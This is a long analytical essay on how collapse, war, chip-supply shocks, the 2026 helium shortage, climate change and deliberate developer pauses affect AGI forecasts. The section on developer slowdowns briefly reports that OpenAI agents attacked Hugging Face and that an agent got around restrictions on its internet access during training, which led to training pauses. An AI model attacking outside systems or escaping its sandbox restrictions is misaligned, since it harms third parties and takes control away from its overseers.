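The anthropologist Joseph Tainter found a similar pattern in whole societies. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for instance by adding officials, soldiers, specialists and canals. The first additions bring large benefits, but later ones require more resources and achieve less. Eventually a society uses so much of its resources to maintain itself that it can't survive a bad harvest or an invasion that it once could have.

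Rome is his best-known case. Plunder at first paid for conquest, but the empire then had to use yearly taxes to defend its long borders. Emperors cut the silver content of their main coin from nearly 100 percent in the first century to less than 5 percent by the 260s. The western empire broke up two centuries later.

Historians dispute how well this explanation fits each collapse, and the benefits of complexity are hard to measure independently. Tainter acknowledged that a new source of energy or a major invention can raise the returns again, and optimists could see AI as such an invention. But he warned that modern states are so connected, and so quick to prop up or absorb a failing neighbor, that the next collapse would have to be global.

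People have lost important techniques before. After the Mycenaean palaces fell around 1200 BC, the Greeks stopped writing for roughly four centuries. Only palace scribes seem to have used the script, so it disappeared with the palaces. Greek craftsmen later built the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device for calculating astronomical cycles, which Nordhaus dates to the first century BC. No surviving machine matched the complexity of its gears until European clockmakers built astronomical clocks in the fourteenth century.

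A technique can disappear even without a collapse. The United States stopped making a classified material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, around 1989. It needed more in the 2000s, but it had kept few records of the process and almost all the experts had retired or left. Recovering the method took years and tens of millions of dollars. Making advanced chips also depends on practical knowledge that engineers never fully write down, so a long interruption could set chipmaking back by more years than the interruption itself lasted.

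### Why surviving societies give a biased record

Only a society that has survived long enough can plot a long, unbroken curve of progress. If 100 separate worlds each went through ten crises, and every crisis had a 20 percent chance of ending technical progress for good, about 11 worlds would still be progressing after the tenth. Historians in those worlds would see a perfect record and might conclude that progress is safe, but the eleventh crisis would still have a 20 percent chance of ending it.

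The bias is strongest for disasters that would leave nobody to study them. We can't estimate the chance of human extinction by counting past extinctions of humanity, because we could only count zero. We have a less biased sample of smaller disasters, such as the collapses of Mycenaean Greece and the western Roman Empire, because other people survived to record them.

A better test of Kurzweil's claim would therefore track each country's research through its own crises, including countries that lost their lead, rather than the best machine in the world. Russia would be a useful case. Its research spending fell by more than half after the Soviet Union broke up, and thousands of its scientists moved abroad. These losses hardly affected worldwide progress in computing, because the leading companies were elsewhere.

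## How would an unstable society change the forecasts?

If the countries that lead AI research went through a collapse like the Soviet Union's, AGI would probably arrive later, and it might not arrive at all. A forecast that assumes a stable society leaves this possibility out, but a standard rule of probability puts it back:

P(AGI) = P(AGI given stability) × P(stability) + P(AGI given disruption) × P(disruption).

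Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving by a chosen date if society stays stable and a 20 percent chance if something disrupts it. If the chance of disruption is 20 percent, the overall chance of AGI by that date is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, or 44 percent.

Dropping the assumption of a stable society lowers this forecast by only 0.06. The drop equals the chance of disruption (0.2) times the amount by which disruption lowers the chance of AGI (0.3). Even if disruption ruled out AGI, the forecast would fall only to 0.40. The correction is large only when disruption is both likely and very damaging to AI research.

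### Why the time horizon matters

The chance of disruption grows with the length of the forecast. If severe disruption has the same chance *q* every year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. Two invented yearly risks give these totals:

| Years ahead | 1% a year | 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% |
| 50 | 39% | 78% |

The stability assumption therefore matters far less for a five-year forecast than for a fifty-year one. The 2023 AI Impacts survey put the date for machines that can do every task at 2047, 24 years ahead. Over that period, a yearly risk of 1 percent adds up to about 21 percent, close to the figure in the first example.

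The totals for long periods overstate the effect on AGI, because AGI might arrive before the disruption. Suppose AGI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in any given year, and a disaster that would permanently end AI research has a 1 percent chance. AGI would then come first about five times in six, however long the wait. A less severe disaster that stopped research for ten years would push a date of 2045 back to 2055 at most, if research resumed where it had left off.

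Real risks also rise and fall over time. A forecaster writing during a major war should assume a higher yearly risk for the next few years than for the 2040s. Short-range forecasts made at such a time are therefore somewhat less safe than they appear in the table.

### One attempt to estimate the risks

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put numbers on several kinds of disruption. They wrote the essay for a forecasting contest, and Sanders worked at OpenAI at the time. Their "transformative AGI" must do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, a higher bar than AGI in the sense used here. They estimated the chance that each of five obstacles would not delay it past the deadline:

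| Possible cause of delay | Chance of avoiding the delay |
|---|---|
| Government regulation | 70% |
| Caution prompted by AI itself | 90% |
| War | 70% |
| Pandemic | 90% |
| Economic depression | 95% |

Multiplying the last three gives a 60 percent chance that no war, pandemic or depression delays AGI past 2043. Including the first two lowers it to 38 percent. Someone who gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2043 in a stable society would therefore lower that to 30 percent after accounting for the three disasters, or 19 percent after accounting for all five risks. If the risk of disasters were spread evenly over the twenty years, a 50 percent chance of AGI within five years would fall only to 44 percent.

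The figure for war combines a 40 percent chance of a severe war by 2042 with a 75 percent chance that such a war would cause enough delay. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that they aren't experts on war, and they relied heavily on other people's forecasts. In 2021, for example, six people with excellent forecasting records estimated a 14 percent chance that a conflict between China and Taiwan would kill at least 100 people within five years. If the annual risk stayed constant, the chance over fifteen years would be 36 percent. But a conflict with 100 deaths might not interrupt chip production.

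The risks also overlap. For example, a war over Taiwan would probably cause a depression. Multiplying the risks' probabilities therefore invites the multiple-stage fallacy described earlier. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to avoid it by assuming at each step that the earlier dangers had not occurred, but this is hard to do by intuition.

Their final estimate of 0.4 percent is low mainly because they doubted that developers would solve the technical problems in time. Removing all five possible disruptions would raise it only to about 1.1 percent. Progress since 2023 is a good reason to revise the technical estimates upward, but not to think that war has become less likely.

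### What frontier AI needs from a working society

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day, needs advanced chips above all. Taiwan made 92 percent of the world's most advanced chips in 2019, and as of 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC made all the leading AI processors, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. TSMC has since begun making AI chips in Arizona, but most of its advanced production is still in Taiwan.

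An invasion could stop this production without damaging the factories, because they depend on engineers who know the process and a constant supply of foreign chemicals, spare parts and software. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chair, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force" because an invasion would make its factories inoperable. Samsung and Intel could take over some of the work, but adapting a chip design to another company's process and getting reliable results can take years.

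AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of chips that supply data quickly. Three companies make nearly all of it, and two, SK hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. In March 2026 SK hynix placed a $7.9 billion order with the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest features on chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. A war in Korea could therefore delay AI development even if Taiwan stayed at peace.

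Demand had already made memory and storage scarce. By early 2026, Western Digital, which makes hard drives for data centers, had sold its whole output for the year. These shortages limit growth for a while, but high prices also give manufacturers a reason to expand. A destroyed factory raises prices too, but someone must rebuild it before supply can recover.

Making chips and running them both require electricity. Taiwan imports more than 90 percent of its energy, so a blockade could shut down its chip factories. In the United States, data centers are often limited by their connection to the grid, and Texas paused grid approvals for them in August 2026. A pause in one state can delay particular projects by months, but companies can build elsewhere or install their own generators. It therefore threatens AI progress much less than the loss of Taiwan's factories would.

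Capital can disappear faster than any of these. Four technology companies planned to spend roughly $725 billion in 2026, but that spending depends on their profits and their investors' confidence, and a crash could destroy both within weeks. The chips and buildings would still be there, so work could resume sooner than after a war. Skilled people are harder to replace. Many leading AI researchers live around San Francisco and London, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think that losing thousands of them to death, conscription or evacuation could set the field back years.

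Trade controls have so far affected who gets chips more than whether anyone makes them. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a license to sell Nvidia's H20 processor to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use as planned. Chinese companies lost access to the hardware, while American companies could keep training their models. Controls on materials that every chipmaker needs can do wider damage.

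### The helium shortage of 2026

The war in Iran tested how well this supply chain copes with a shock. On 28 February 2026, Iranian drones and missiles hit Ras Laffan, a Qatari industrial complex that supplied about 30 percent of the world's helium. Chip factories use the gas to cool wafers, the silicon discs that chips are made from, and to find tiny leaks in vacuum chambers. Tom's Hardware reported that the factories had no good substitute for helium and that its price had risen by 40 to 100 percent. Some analysts expected Qatar to need about five years to regain its lost capacity.

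Taiwan was especially exposed. It got nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). Most forecasts of AI progress would not have reflected this growing dependence on one distant supplier.

By July the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). A temporary Chinese export ban had made it harder to find new suppliers. But the shortage continued, and in late October *Khủng hoảng heli bủa vây ngành chip và bán dẫn* (VnExpress, 2026) still described it as severe enough to threaten the production of AI chips.

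There is little sign that the shortage stopped AI development. Fortune reported that Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to late July was more than double that of a year earlier. This evidence is encouraging but imperfect, because chips take months to make and factories keep stocks of gas. Other countries could also supply the missing gas, whereas none would have equivalent factories standing idle if a war closed TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

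### When developers slow down on purpose

Unlike a disaster, a deliberate slowdown leaves factories standing and researchers at work, so the people who order a pause can also end it. Forecasts should still account for it, because some assume that nobody will choose to slow down.

In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. Anthropic disclosed on 31 August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later.

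A broader pause followed in September, after an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models and said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In early October, however, it published the 722 mathematical manuscripts described earlier, a few days after Google announced a new frontier model. These pauses delayed particular models and experiments but did not end the work.

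A two-week pause is less than 1 percent of a five-year forecast, but repeated pauses would matter more. If companies stopped work for three months of every year, five years of progress would take nearly seven. A pause by one company delays the frontier less than it delays that company, because its competitors continue.

Calls for a general slowdown have so far produced few commitments. When Amodei called for companies to pace development in September 2026, Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's pledge to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The pledge could lead to more pauses, but it doesn't limit how fast either company develops AI. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Donald Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI.

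Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought governments would act once machines could think, talk and take people's jobs. They estimated a 30 percent chance that regulation would cause enough delay. That estimate may turn out to be right, but the events of 2026 don't settle it, because a government can resist regulation for years and then impose it within weeks of a disaster.

### Could climate change cause a collapse?

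Climate change could interrupt AI more severely than a pause, though probably much later. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that scientists have neglected the worst possible outcomes of climate change. It defines societal collapse as political fragmentation or state failure, together with a fast, lasting and significant loss of capital and of the society's identity. Such a collapse in the countries that make chips would stop frontier AI development, which needs both capital and functioning states.

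They give several reasons for concern. Changes in climate contributed to the fall of some earlier societies. Warming could trigger other disasters, such as wars and epidemics, or cause many smaller failures that spread and reinforce one another, as bank failures did in 2008. Warming could also leave a society too weak to recover from another disaster. For example, a country might survive a war in a stable climate but not after ten years of poor harvests.

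Food is the clearest example. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four largest maize-producing regions, which found that the yearly chance of losing more than 10 percent of production rises from 7 percent at 2°C of warming to 86 percent at 4°C. If governments then banned food exports, as several did when prices rose in 2007 and 2008, importing countries could run short even if the world still grew enough to feed everyone.

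Critics objected mainly to the emissions assumed in such warnings. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study catastrophe but thought researchers already focused too much on implausible scenarios. The scenario Kemp and colleagues used to map extreme heat assumes that the world will still rely heavily on coal in 2100. For a more plausible high-emissions scenario, Burgess and colleagues cited economic damage of about 2 to 15 percent of world output in 2100. They expected income per person to more than double in most countries. If income doubled and climate damage then reduced it by 15 percent, people would still have 1.7 times their current income.

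In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued that catastrophe doesn't require extreme warming, because a smaller shock could be enough if society is fragile or reacts badly. They divided the risk into five layers: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of society and the human response. They calculated that if each layer has a 99 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, there is still about a 5 percent chance that at least one fails.

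The arithmetic is right, but they chose the 99 percent only for illustration. The calculation also treats a failure in any single layer as enough to cause a catastrophe. Emissions harm nobody unless the Earth warms in response, and a well-prepared society can absorb impacts that would ruin a fragile one. If a catastrophe needs several layers to fail together, the chance could be far below 5 percent. But the layers affect one another, so one failure makes the next more likely. The damage estimates that Burgess and colleagues cite don't help much here, because economic models rarely include wars or cascading failures.

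Newer work supports the critics on emissions. According to Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, the highest path in the scenarios that climate modelers published in 2026 reaches 3.3°C of warming in 2100, with a range of 2.6 to 4.4°C. The highest paths in earlier generations of scenarios reached 4.6 to 4.9°C. Van Vuuren (2026) and his coauthors, who designed the new scenarios, judged the old emissions implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent trends. Current policies would lead to about 2.9°C.

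*New Global Climate Scenarios*, from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, warns that warming could still exceed 4°C if the climate is more sensitive than scientists' best estimate. The new high scenario delays the temperature that modelers had previously projected for 2100 until around 2150.

Tipping points could also make warming continue on its own. These are thresholds beyond which part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet or the Amazon rainforest, undergoes changes that are hard to reverse. Ripple, Wolf and colleagues argue in *The risk of a hothouse Earth trajectory* that crossing one threshold could trigger others and lock in much higher temperatures even if people cut emissions. They say scientists don't know precisely how close this danger is. A scientist quoted in Eos' *Earth's climate may go from greenhouse to hothouse* considers this outcome unlikely but plausible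 enough that the world should be concerned.

How much climate change affects AI forecasts depends mostly on timing. Under current policies, the world would pass 2°C of warming around 2050, later than several of the AGI dates given earlier. Climate change should therefore lower the chance of AGI by 2100 more than the chance of AGI by 2035. It can still cause smaller interruptions much sooner. During a severe drought in 2021, TSMC had to truck water to some of its Taiwanese factories.

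### Have predictions of collapse usually failed?

People have predicted the end of civilization many times. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay in Palladium magazine, lists some of the best-known cases. British politicians in the 1930s expected bombers to wipe out European civilization. Paul Ehrlich predicted in 1968 that overpopulation would cause mass starvation in the 1970s. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) warned of exhausted resources and worldwide pollution. The essay notes that the Second World War killed about 7 percent of Europe's people, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, and that Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their prewar populations in about a decade.

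This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of collapse. False alarms can also do harm. Burgess and colleagues link the fear of overpopulation to forced sterilization programs and China's one-child policy.

But the record is weak evidence against risks that were real but small. If ten disasters each had a 5 percent chance of happening, none of them would happen about 60 percent of the time. Some predictions failed because people acted on the warning. The essay credits new laws and technology with cleaning up smog and acid rain, so some of its own examples did not solve themselves. It also dismisses nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, more firmly than the evidence supports, since researchers still disagree about how much smoke would rise and how long it would stay in the atmosphere.

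A disruption can delay AI for years without destroying civilization, as the Second World War set back research in much of Europe. A forecaster who considers only total collapse will miss the disasters most likely to interrupt chipmaking.

### Crises that speed up research

Some crises make governments spend far more on research. The Manhattan Project, in which the United States built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, cost about $2 billion and employed roughly 130,000 people at its peak. In peacetime, no government would have spent so much on an unproven weapon. The project tested a bomb in July 1945, less than three years after the army took charge. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States founded NASA and the research agency now called DARPA within a year.

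The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that American wartime research contracts helped create local centers of innovation that lasted for decades after the war.

Rivalry has a similar effect on AI. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 partly because of worries about China and about American dependence on Taiwan. The act set aside about $39 billion to support chip manufacturing in the United States. If the factories it funds succeed, a later war over Taiwan would do less damage to AI. A government that believed its rival was close to superintelligence might spend much more and remove the permit requirements and safety rules that slow its own companies.

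In the formula, the chance of AGI given disruption can therefore be higher than the chance given stability. If the chance given disruption were 60 percent in the first example instead of 20, the overall chance of AGI would be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.52. A forecast that assumed stability would put it at 50 percent, which is too low.

Whether a crisis speeds up AI probably depends on what it leaves intact. The Manhattan Project's factories were far from the fighting, and its designers didn't need parts from Japan or Germany. A cold war in which chips still flow from Taiwan could accelerate AI, but a war that closed TSMC's factories would leave governments short of chips, however much money they had. The armed forces might also take chips and engineers away from AGI for drones or codebreaking, if governments expected those to do more to win the war.

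### AI may cause the disruption that its forecasts exclude

So far the calculation has treated AI progress and social stability as separate, but AI progress could make society less stable. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders ask how Russia or China would react if an American company were close to AGI. Their leaders might expect to lose their export markets and military standing within a few years and decide to attack while they still could. Because of this danger, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised their estimate of severe war to 40 percent. Without it, they would have leaned toward about 30 percent for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and about 10 percent for a global war. AI could also help someone start a pandemic, put many people out of work at once or make financial crises worse.

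This changes the calculation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that any disruption prevents AGI from arriving by the chosen date.

| AI progress | Chance of AGI if nothing interferes | Chance of disruption | Chance of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 90% | 30% | 63% |
| Slow | 10% | 10% | 9% |
| Average | 50% | 20% | 36% |

Multiplying the two averages, 0.5 and 0.8, gives 40 percent. The correct answer is 36 percent, because disruption is most likely in the futures where AGI was on its way.

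In the same example, the instruction to assume a stable society can be read in two ways. A respondent who ignores disruption will answer 50 percent. One who considers only the cases where society stays stable will answer 45 percent (0.36 divided by 0.8), because AI progress was more often slow in those cases. Only the second answer belongs in the formula at the start, where it gives the correct total of 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36. We can't tell from the surveys which reading their respondents had in mind.

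The pauses of 2026 are a small, real example of AI progress leading to its own interruption, because OpenAI would have had less reason to stop if the agents had been less capable.

### A crisis that needs superintelligence may prevent its construction

For people who hope that AI will rescue society, the relevant part of the formula is the chance of AGI in futures where something disrupts society. In the first example, that chance was only 20 percent, compared with 44 percent overall. If the disruption is the crisis that AI is supposed to solve, the chance of rescue can't be higher than 20 percent, and it will be lower if AGI alone isn't enough.

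The problem is worst for sudden, severe crises. A nuclear war could destroy power grids and end trade within days, and a deadly pandemic could keep engineers away from chip factories for months. Nobody could start building a superintelligence during such a crisis, so the AI would have to exist already to help. It would also need maintenance. If a tenth of a data center's chips failed every year (an invented rate) and nobody could make new ones, about half would be left after six or seven years.

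The difficulty is smaller when most of the harm comes late. Carbon dioxide emitted today will still be warming the planet in 2080, and chip factories may run normally for most of that time. It is therefore easier to imagine an AI being built before the worst damage from climate change than from any other crisis, as long as warming doesn't first contribute to a war or a food crisis that interrupts AI development.

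A crisis can also do only limited harm to AI research, as Covid-19 did. A depression confined to one continent might spare most chipmaking. But in such crises, governments would still have working hospitals, laboratories and tax offices, and could do a great deal without superintelligence.
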